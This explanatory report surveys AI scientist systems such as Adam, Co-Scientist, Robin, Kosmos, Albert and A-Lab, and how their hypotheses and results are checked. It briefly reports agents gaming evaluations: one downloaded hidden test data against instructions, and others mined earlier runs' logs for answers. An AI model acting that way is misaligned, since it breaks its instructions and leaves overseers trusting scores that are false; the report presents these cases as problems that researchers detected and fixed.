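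A laboratory loop that optimises a target is harder to classify. The system might mix a material, measure how well it conducts, and use the result to choose the next mixture. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls this a self-driving laboratory. Each choice depends on a prediction that could be false, such as "more lithium will improve conduction", so the loop has hypotheses in a weak sense. But it can be highly autonomous in choosing and running experiments, and can find a useful material, without explaining why the material works. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also form and revise hypotheses or theories.

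### Adam

King traces self-driving laboratories back to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that appeared in 2015. Eve's predecessor, Adam, worked more like a scientist testing competing explanations. King and colleagues described it in papers in 2004 and 2009, long before language models could take part in research. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes in a repeating cycle:

1. It represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic.
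2. It selected experiments that would help to tell the hypotheses apart.
3. Its laboratory robots carried out the experiments.
4. It interpreted the data, revised the probability of each hypothesis and started again.

For a simple illustration, suppose that gene A and gene B are equally likely to be the source of an enzyme. Yeast without gene A has a 90% chance of growing poorly if A is the source, and a 10% chance if B is. If the culture does grow poorly, the probability that A is the source rises to

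(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

The choice of experiment matters because an experiment with the same expected outcome under both hypotheses would leave the probability at 50%, however carefully the robot performed it.

King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle. People chose Adam's field and designed its formal language, which limited the kinds of hypothesis it could express. A language model can propose hypotheses about almost anything, but it doesn't automatically keep an explicit record of how likely each one is. The table compares Adam with three of the other cases.

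| Decision | Robot with a fixed procedure | Proof from one prompt | Optimising laboratory | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Hypothesis | Person | System | Predictions only | System |
| Design | Person | System | System | System |
| Running | System | System | System | System |
| Interpretation | Person | System | System | System |
| Acceptance | Person | Person, with a proof checker | Person | System updates probabilities; people decide what to publish |

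### The case against autonomous AI scientists

People chose the problem in all four columns. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that this dependence on people comes from how developers build the systems, and that larger models and better scaffolds won't remove it. They limit the argument to the natural sciences and accept that mathematics is different, because a proof checker can verify a proof within seconds. Their argument has four premises.

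The argument starts from the premise that AI pushes research towards problems that are easy to measure. A program can design materials for any property that someone specifies, but battery scientists have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is the real bottleneck. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6%. That analysis covers people who use AI tools, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent would choose problems. A better reply to the argument is that agents have already chosen questions within a field. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a system of agents took three psychology studies with human participants from initial idea to manuscript, while people launched and monitored the experiments and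 later picked the final versions of figures.

However, choosing a good research question is harder than just choosing one. After 180 agent runs on more than 60 machine-learning ideas, *NeuriCo* concluded that agents execute research well but can't judge its quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* likewise found that agents are poor judges of what makes research worth publishing. These studies support the premise more directly than the publication statistics do.

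Bisht and colleagues next argue that models learn from a misleading record of science, because papers rarely describe failed experiments or the practical knowledge that makes a procedure work. In a 2016 study they cite, a model trained partly on unpublished failures beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. But this result also suggests that giving models the missing data would help. Agents can produce some of it by running experiments and recording what fails. This is quick in a simulation and slow in a chemistry laboratory, so their argument is strongest where each experiment takes weeks. Bisht and colleagues also propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis publicly before testing it. The register would preserve failures and show how many attempts preceded each published success.

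Their third premise is that training models on people's preferences makes the models' ideas too similar. To test this, the researchers gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 for identical meanings. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 on average, and repeated answers from a single model scored 0.72. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6.

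Asking several models therefore adds less variety than a scientist might hope. The cause of the similarity is less clear. All the answers extended the same paper, so some overlap was inevitable, and two hypotheses that contradict each other can score as similar because they concern the same subject. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside those of ten scientists given the same paper. Comparing finished models also can't isolate the effect of preference training, and the researchers say only that their results are consistent with such an effect.

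The last premise concerns testing. Many benchmarks reward one correct prediction, while real investigations require a scientist to change course when an experiment goes wrong. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The study is good evidence of a weakness in the agents it tested, whereas a poor benchmark leaves their ability unknown. Bisht and colleagues also say that current agents have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the models that made the predictions. That is too broad a claim about AI in general, since Adam revised its hypotheses after physical experiments. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* also lists several recent systems with physical tests, including one that explored an optical effect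 on real equipment.

The conclusion that better scaffolds won't be enough relies partly on the same study of agent runs, in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for only 1.5%. But on a set of 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks that Scripps AI Enablement describes, changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 63.9 to 73.3, a larger difference than the 3.8-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. How much a scaffold matters evidently depends on the task and on which scaffolds the researchers compare.

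Bisht and colleagues also set a demanding standard for autonomy. They call a system a "co-scientist" if people still specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the experiments or interpret the results. An agent that made every decision but needed a technician to handle the samples would count as a co-scientist. They give good evidence that current agents need human judgment in the natural sciences. They don't establish that agents always will, and they regard autonomous AI scientists as a goal worth pursuing.

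### Adding and removing human direction

If human judgment matters, removing it should make the research worse. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates one hypothesis at a time, with or without human direction. In steered mode, a scientist chooses, edits or replaces the next hypothesis between rounds, and in autonomous mode the agent pursues its own proposal.

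Queen and colleagues compared an agent steered by a scientist with an autonomous version on predicting how mutations change what a protein does. They scored each by how well its predicted ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Across 217 sets of measurements, the median score was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without. The steered agent scored higher on 134 of the 217 sets. The scientist had directed it to learn the effects of mutations from the measurements, while the autonomous version mainly combined the scores of existing prediction programs.

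The difference is statistically significant across proteins, but it comes from one steered project and one autonomous one. A different scientist or a second autonomous run might have changed the result by more than 0.02. Researchers also had to intervene to make the autonomous score trustworthy. In an earlier round, the agent had downloaded the hidden test data despite instructions not to. A separate audit agent traced the download, and the researchers restored a saved copy from before that round, blocked the source and restarted the work.

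Human steering seems to have mattered more when the goal was harder to express as a number. An astronomer used the system to estimate distances to galaxies over 16 rounds and 190 versions of a model. The astronomer repeatedly had to restate the aim and decided when to stop. An economist studying home insurance costs in Florida had to keep correcting the agent when it tried to draw causal conclusions from descriptive data. These are the experts' own accounts, and neither project had an autonomous version for comparison.

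Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, replaced the scientist with a model of one researcher's taste. The model contained 54 linked statements, most drawn from interviews, on matters such as what counts as a real result. Agents designed and tested ways for a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. In one version of the experiment, the agents consulted the taste model about what to read, test and analyse next. In the other, they decided for themselves. In both, the agents had to write down a prediction and the result that would refute it before each test.

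The taste model did not clearly improve scores. The best controller trained by the version without it scored 91.0 out of 100, compared with 88.5 for the best one trained by the version with it. The version with the taste model reached 92.4 by adding a collision filter to a finished controller, but that figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best of five filter settings using the test itself. The two versions refuted a similar share of their own hypotheses, 20 of 27 with the taste model and 19 of 27 without.

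The agents differed mainly in what they explored. Five experiments with the taste model tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, while none of the 34 experiments without it did. Agents without the taste model also diagnosed the same faulty training example in about seven separate lines of research before one of them acted on the diagnosis.

A different researcher operated each version, so some of these differences may come from the operators. People also still directed the version without the taste model, by choosing the problem, the scoring rule and the limits on what agents could change. Zhang and colleagues credit the written predictions with keeping the agents from trying endless small variations, as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did. In one case, the agents recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because they had predicted at least three. But both versions used written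 predictions, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

### Eight frameworks and a full research cycle

In January 2026, Agrawal, Anadkat and colleagues posted *Can AI Conduct Autonomous Scientific Research?* on the biology preprint server bioRxiv. They tested eight open-source frameworks on two real drug design tasks. Gulluoglu and colleagues report that none succeeded, and Scripps AI Enablement adds that none completed a full research cycle. Because the paper was posted in January, the frameworks could not have used models released later in 2026.

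The field of research probably matters as well. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a complete paper and a simulated peer review. The system works on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

Gulluoglu and colleagues tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5. On the question about inflammatory diseases, both models suggested sensible datasets but never tried to download them. The researchers then combined data from nine studies into one file, using AI as a coding assistant, and gave it to Claude and Kosmos, which both completed an analysis. The systems had to predict which patients would respond in a study left out of training, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Kosmos averaged 0.51 and Claude about 0.45, while the human-led work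 reached 0.61 to 0.63. Gulluoglu and colleagues suggest that the systems tried too few kinds of model, which a more detailed prompt might have fixed.

A second problem was to read chemical structures from drawings in papers. The autonomous systems often found a compound's name in the text and looked up its structure online instead. The human-led version also did poorly, getting only about 10% of its answers right. The only autonomous success came from Kosmos, which matched a human expert at predicting properties of possible drugs from small, ready-made datasets.

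## Generating hypotheses and testing them in the laboratory

A language model can write a hundred hypotheses in the time a biologist needs to prepare one dish of cells. Several systems now generate hypotheses for laboratories to test, and the results give some idea of how good the hypotheses are.

### What makes a hypothesis good

A good hypothesis is new, testable, plausible and worth testing. The claim that an established leukaemia drug slows leukaemia is plausible but not new. The claim that moonlight causes leukaemia might be new, but nothing in biology makes it likely. The claim that a drug "restores the body's balance" predicts no particular measurement, so no experiment could count against it. A hypothesis can also be new, testable and plausible but not worth testing, because the effect it predicts is too small to matter.

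Novel hypotheses tend to be less plausible, because the most plausible ones are close to what people already know. Suppose a laboratory has time for ten experiments. If it tests ten safe hypotheses, each with a 50% chance of being confirmed, it will confirm five on average. If it tests ten bold ones, each with a 5% chance, it will confirm 0.5 on average and has a 60% chance of confirming none. Testing the bold ones is better on average only if one bold result is worth more than ten safe ones.

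Language models make hypotheses easy to produce, but experiments cost as much as before. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the most urgent question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A system that proposes hypotheses therefore also needs a way to choose the few worth testing in an experiment.

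### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a group of agents, built on its Gemini models, that generates, debates and improves hypotheses. It works roughly as follows:

1. A scientist describes the research goal, with any limits on the methods.
2. Agents search the literature and propose hypotheses.
3. Other agents criticise each proposal, looking for errors and for earlier work that already contains the idea.
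4. A model compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one each time, sometimes after a simulated debate.
5. The software turns the wins and losses into a rating for each hypothesis.
6. Agents revise and combine the highest-rated hypotheses, and the new versions go back to step 3.

The ratings use the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the predicted probability that A wins a comparison is

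P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

With equal ratings, the probability is one half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. After each comparison, both ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted probability),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. If *K* is 32 and A leads by 200 points, A gains about 8 points for the expected win but loses about 24 for a surprising defeat. The system can therefore rank many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

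### What the ranking leaves open

An Elo rating predicts which hypothesis a model will prefer, but it doesn't show whether that hypothesis is true. One hypothesis will rank first even if every hypothesis in the set is false. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every hypothesis would leave the predictions unchanged, and no particular score means that a hypothesis is likely to be true.

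The judge may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the hypotheses, since both learned from much the same literature. Revision can make this worse because step 6 keeps whatever wins comparisons, so making a hypothesis more persuasive can raise its rating, much as an agent can learn to exploit a faulty test. Automated evaluations of Co-Scientist found that its hypotheses improved as it used more computing power, but those evaluations included no experiments.

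Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, ranks its hypotheses by a closely related method. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the system's model judge with human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair of hypotheses twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

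This is good evidence that the judge can replace the experts when there are too many comparisons for people to make, but weaker evidence that it judges well. The judge's instructions came from a model that had read a set of expert comparisons, so some agreement was to be expected. The experts were also inconsistent, which makes them an uncertain standard, and consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is right.

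### Co-Scientist's laboratory results

The version of Co-Scientist that Google described in 2025 did not perform or analyse experiments, as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Kosmos*. People tested its ideas in three areas of biomedicine, and *Nature* published the results in May 2026.

The system proposed new uses for existing drugs, alone and in combination, against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Some inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory at concentrations that patients could tolerate. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. Many compounds that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, because a dish has no liver to break down the drug and no healthy organs for it to damage.

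The second project looked for treatments for liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes the work of Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford. Co-Scientist suggested targets among the chemical changes that alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced fibrosis in organoids, which are small clumps of human liver tissue grown in Peltz's laboratory. Liver cells also regenerated.

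Peltz used a single, carefully prepared prompt. He told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that the prompt specified both the area to explore and the organoids to use for the tests. He had therefore already chosen the problem, the kind of mechanism and the experiment, and Co-Scientist supplied the targets. He added that in most cases a scientist needs to go back and forth with the system to define the question better.

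In the third project, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation for how bacteria pass on genes involved in antibiotic resistance. The explanation matched experimental results that researchers had obtained but not yet published, so the system could not have copied it from a paper reporting those results. This makes the project a better test of originality than the other two. But the people who wrote the question knew the answer, and their framing may have helped the system find it. Earlier papers could also have contained most of the clues.

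Selection matters in all three areas, so judging Co-Scientist fairly also requires knowing how many candidates it proposed, how many were picked by people, and how many of those failed.

### Robin's search for an eye drug

For Robin's first project, the researchers gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina engulfs and digests the waste that light-sensitive cells shed. Robin read 151 papers, considered ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and chose to look for drugs that make the cells behind the retina engulf more waste.

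| Step | Number | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed in round one | 30 | Robin |
| Candidates tested in round one | 5 | People took the top five in Robin's ranking |
| Candidates tested in round two | 10 | People, from Robin's new proposals |
| Reported hits | at least 3 | Robin's analysis, with a human analysis for comparison |

Human researchers ran all the experiments. They exposed the cells to each drug for an hour, then added tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Robin had recommended using real waste from light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. They then gave the data to Robin, which analysed them and proposed the next experiment.

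In the first round, the compound Y-27632 increased the uptake of beads. It blocks the enzyme ROCK, which helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affected, and found that a gene for pumping fats out of the cell had become three times as active. In the second round, Robin proposed ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists KL001 as another hit.

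The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis and a human analysis of the same data both found that the drug worked, but Robin's showed a 7.5-fold increase in uptake and the human's showed a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also corrected for background light, but it was minimal, so the correction doesn't seem to explain the gap. Analysts have to decide which signals come from healthy single cells and which from debris, and different choices can change the result.

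Robin's analysis also ranked ripasudil above Y-27632, but the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. The fivefold higher concentration could explain some or all of ripasudil's advantage. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need tests at other doses.

These first tests used a standard laboratory cell line. The version of the study published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds tests in cells taken directly from human retinas (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*). These added tests make it more likely that the effect is real in human eyes, but only trials in patients can show whether it would slow the loss of sight.

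Much of the idea was already in print. Scientists had proposed ROCK inhibitors for other eye diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration, and one of the papers Robin read showed that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells engulf material. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form because of this effect. Some people called the idea obvious in retrospect, and in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, one of the system's developers replies that this reaction shows they believe it. The team also accepts that the idea was not comparable to "move 37", a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

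Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine sees a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step", in a commentary that accompanied the *Nature* papers and was quoted by Clinical Laboratory International. Robin was involved in such a cycle, but people chose the disease, the number of drugs to test and the material for the cells to swallow, and they told Robin which type of analysis to run. Its data-analysis agent also depended heavily on instructions written by experts. Robin called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the developers eventually stopped letting it choose and fixed the order.

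### Kosmos and discoveries from existing data

Kosmos automates more of the research process by working only with existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, the system launches up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature, and adds summaries of the results to a shared record. It uses this record to plan the next cycle. After up to 12 hours, it writes several reports in which every statement links to a paper or a piece of code.

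Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three repeated findings that people had already made, two added support for known findings, one was a new method of analysis, and one was a mechanism of ageing in nerve cells that the researchers describe as previously unknown. Scientists had collected all the data beforehand, and experts checked the results mostly by doing their own analyses.

For one of the repeated findings, Kosmos analyzed measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. It concluded, as the original researchers had, that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. Kosmos went further and claimed to rule out new production, but its data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, so they could not show how fast the brain was making it.

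The project on heart scarring came closer to a new biological claim. People gave Kosmos genetic data and told it which statistical packages to use. Kosmos and a human team that analysed the same data both found that a protein called SOD2 probably reduces scarring, and their analyses agreed on 31 of 32 relevant proteins. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the control of SOD2 by altering a binding site that current databases do not predict. When the paper came out in November 2025, laboratory tests of this mechanism were still under way.

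This pattern of sound analysis and less reliable explanation also shows up in a check of 102 statements from three reports. Experts marked each statement as supported or refuted without seeing the code or paper behind it. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
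| Interpretations that combine the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A new hypothesis would usually be an interpretation, and about four in ten interpretations were wrong. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the low accuracy fits what Gulluoglu and colleagues found when they received a polished report from Kosmos that contained serious errors.

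Kosmos's developers also estimate how much human work a run replaces. They assume that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, so reading 1,500 papers and doing 166 analyses would take about 707 hours, or roughly four working months. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated about six months. The first estimate assumes that a person would have had to do everything Kosmos did, but an expert who already knew the field might have skipped most of the papers. Neither estimate is comparable with METR's time horizon, because nobody timed a person doing the work.

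### Discovering the laws of a simulated world

In real biology, nobody knows all the true answers, so it is hard to tell what a system has missed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research, avoided this problem by inventing its own laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an agent system that has to discover those laws by experiment.

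Five simulated worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so remembered science can mislead the agents. After an initial exploration, one agent proposes competing hypotheses, a second, called the Director, chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment with three to six simulated instruments. The Director also decides when the theory is complete. If it hasn't stopped after 24 hours, it has to submit the best theory so far.

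| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

These were the strongest results among the models tested up to June 2026, and scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. No model found certain rules in ecology, genetics and physics. When a Director submitted a theory with two rules missing, it had either run out of time or wrongly treated the theory as complete. Wrongly treating a theory as complete would be a serious error in a real laboratory, where no one could look up the missing rules.

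The scoring is generous. Each model had three runs per world, and only its best run counted. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule on each run would get a perfect score about 70% of the time. The scoring also ignores false rules. A theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scores the same as one with only the three correct rules, even though a scientist reading the first theory would not know which rules to trust.

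In early versions, agents could see the logs of previous runs, and some looked there for answers instead of doing experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from one another. Queen and colleagues had a similar problem when their agent downloaded the hidden test data.

In a second test, Albert must mix 40 ingredients into the best alloy it can, with random error in each measurement. An agent that picks the highest reading will tend to pick one that is too high by chance. If 20 equally good alloys have measurement errors with a standard deviation of five points, the highest of the 20 readings will be about nine points too high on average. The agent can reduce this risk by measuring its chosen alloy again, but each experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. When able to write code, Gemini 3.1 made the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with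 35 for GPT-5.4. Extra tools and memory improved results surprisingly little overall, partly because some agents wrote search programs too large to finish.

### Protein design

Protein design allows a much simpler test. Suppose a general-purpose language model designs proteins to bind to a chosen target molecule, specialised biology models help choose the candidates, and a laboratory finds that 11% of the designs bind.

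Design and test are well separated here. The laboratory measures whether a protein binds to its target, so the result doesn't depend on whether a judge finds the model's reasoning persuasive. The laboratory can count the failures along with the successes.

An 11% success rate can be useful if tests are cheap. If each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success. The same rate would be too low for experiments that each take a year. The rate would also measure the whole procedure, including the specialised models, rather than what the language model could do alone. Binding is only the first requirement for a useful protein, which may also have to block a virus or survive in the bloodstream.

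### Do models only recombine what they have read?

Critics often argue that a language model cannot discover anything new because it can only rearrange what it learned from existing text. Rowstron and Chadha built Albert partly in response to this view. Robin's main idea seems to support the critics, since it combined a known drug effect with a known feature of the disease.

Combining known facts can produce new knowledge. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Scientists understood how the drug worked by 2010, but only about ten years later did they discover that blocking BRAF also protects against hearing loss, and they found this by screening large numbers of drugs. The information was available all that time, but nobody had put it together. A system that reads hundreds of papers in a day could find many such connections,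 and each would be a discovery if an experiment confirmed it.

It is hard to tell whether a model has made a connection itself or remembered someone else's. This problem arose when Kosmos studied the wiring of nerve cells in five species and reached the main conclusions of a preprint that was already online. Its developers reran it with models trained before the preprint appeared, and it reached the two main numerical findings again. They also found no sign that its literature search had opened the preprint. This kind of control takes little extra work and would strengthen most claims that an AI system has found something new.

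Albert answers the objection more directly, because its models found rules that did not hold on Earth and that ARIA keeps secret. They found them through experiments, which supply information that was not in the training data. A critic could still reply that the hidden rules may combine familiar parts, such as thresholds and delays, in an unfamiliar way. Rowstron and Chadha raise a similar worry that if models help to write the simulated worlds, the worlds may suit those models.

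Models can find new things, but it is still an open question whether they can introduce a concept on the scale of the gene or natural selection, which changed the questions biologists ask. None of these systems has done so, and very few human scientists have. Rowstron and Chadha say they are unsure whether models can go "against the canon" in this way and invite suggestions for an experiment that would settle it.

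### Do research agents narrow the search?

Even if each idea is new, many may crowd into the same few areas. In 2026, researchers used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas across several scientific fields, then compared them with papers written by people. The AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area. They stayed closer to the literature the agents had started from than later human work did, and they were less like the research people went on to do. They also fell in areas where past work had less impact.

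The comparison is somewhat uneven, because scientists drop their weaker ideas and reviewers reject others before papers are published, while most of the AI ideas had gone through no comparable selection. That could explain why the AI ideas fell in areas of lower impact. It is a poor explanation for their crowding, because selection usually makes a group more alike, and the human papers were still more varied.

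An idea that differs from later human research is also not clearly a bad one. People may have left it alone because it was bad or because they overlooked it, and only testing it can show which. Ideas close to the literature can be useful too, as Robin's work on ripasudil suggests, and a laboratory looking for a new use for a safe drug may want them. The danger is greater for a whole field, if thousands of laboratories ask similar models similar questions and all explore the same small area.

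There are signs that research narrows when people use AI tools. Zou (2026), in *Study says AI narrows research focus*, reports that citations in AI-driven studies cluster around a small number of foundational AI papers. According to the article, AI speeds up work on known problems, where data are plentiful, and draws researchers away from unexplored ones. On this account, the shortage of data causes much of the narrowing, and a model that wrote more varied hypotheses would not fix it.

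Using a different model in each laboratory would probably help only a little. Bisht and colleagues got only 3.6 distinct ideas from ten models that had read the same paper. In a computer simulation of a research community, access to a shared AI system made the researchers more alike, and giving each researcher a personalised version had mixed results. Giving agents different starting material may help more. An agent that receives a laboratory's unpublished measurements, including its failed experiments, can use data the other agents lack. Laboratories could also reserve part of their budget for low-ranked hypotheses that are far from existing work, and compare their success rate with that of the other hypotheses they test.

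## Verifying claims that cannot be proved

Comparing how often different kinds of hypotheses succeed is useful only if the tests are reliable. A proof checker can determine whether a mathematical argument is valid, but most scientific claims cannot be proved mathematically, so researchers have to use weaker checks. A false claim can pass any of these.

### Checks from strongest to weakest

Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how easily a system could pass without being right. They rank proof checkers first and a model's opinion of its own work last. The table applies the same idea to empirical claims and adds statistical tests and replication.

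| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | The program gives the right output in the cases tested | Other cases, and code written to fool the test |
| Physical measurement | The instrument gave this reading for this sample | A wrong interpretation of the reading |
| Statistical test | Chance alone would rarely produce the result | Biased data, a hidden common cause, unreported attempts |
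| Replication | The result appears again when someone repeats the work | A mistake in the method that both studies used |
| Human review | Experts find the account convincing | Faults in code or data that they did not examine |
| A model's own opinion | The work resembles what the model rates highly | Mistakes that the writer and the judge share |

The order is rough. An independent replication is better evidence than the original statistical test alone, but it comes lower here because it has the same weaknesses as the test it repeats.

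A single project usually produces several claims that need different checks. Suppose an agent finds an equation that predicts measurements the agent has never seen. A program can confirm the predictions, but many other equations might fit the same data, so the claim that this one is a law of nature remains untested. Ding and colleagues warn that readers who trust the well-tested claim tend to trust the untested one too.

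### A-Lab's disputed materials

Physical measurements are hard to fake, but someone or something has to interpret them. Szymanski, Rendy and Fei (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. It worked as follows:

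1. The researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that a standard catalogue of known crystals did not contain.
2. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients.
3. An instrument aimed X-rays at the resulting powder and recorded the angles at which they came out strongly.
4. Software compared this pattern with the expected one and decided whether the powder contained the target.
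5. If it did not, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

The dispute concerns step 4. An X-ray pattern depends on how a crystal's atoms are arranged, so it works somewhat like a fingerprint. But two materials can have nearly the same pattern, and a mixture of known materials can look like a new one. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the 36 compounds classed as full successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

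| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The expected pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The catalogue already contained the compound | 3 |

They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The most common problem involved compounds with two similar metals. The predictions gave each metal its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals the metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. For one oxide of magnesium and nickel, the ordered version should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Software that had considered the known disordered version could have caught this error. For a compound containing tin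 and antimony, the two metals scatter X-rays in nearly the same way, so the ordered and disordered patterns are almost identical, and no analysis of the measured pattern could have shown which version was present.

Leeman and colleagues worked from published graphs, which gave them poorer data than the originals. A-Lab's own team later analysed the original patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, reported this in *Author Correction*, which Helix, a Northwestern University magazine, dates to January 2026. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science.

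The correction upholds most of A-Lab's identifications, though critics had faulted nearly all of them. The two sides may be answering different questions, because a powder can contain the right elements in roughly the right structure without its atoms being ordered as predicted. The team largely conceded the objections to its claim of novelty, which had made the result famous.

Automation makes this kind of error harder to notice. When the software wrongly reports a success, the laboratory stops looking for a better recipe, and no later step reveals the mistake. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, conceded early on that a person could analyse the patterns better. *Dara* (2025) describes software that tests several competing explanations of each pattern and matched a human expert at identifying what a sample contained. Testing several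 explanations reduces the risk of overlooking a known material, but researchers still need a different kind of measurement when two explanations predict the same pattern.

### Combining several statistical tests

Some claims are too broad for a single measurement. An example is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system called Popper that tests several consequences of such a claim and combines the results:

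1. One agent proposes a test. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the data themselves.
2. A model judges whether the test is relevant to the claim and rejects it if not.
3. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
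5. The process stops when the product reaches a set threshold or the allowance of tests runs out.

An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. Large values are evidence for the hypothesis, and values below 1 count against it. Suppose three tests give 4, 0.8 and 7. The product is

4 × 0.8 × 7 = 22.4.

For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the hypothesis passes. After two tests the product was 3.2, so the system would have continued testing.

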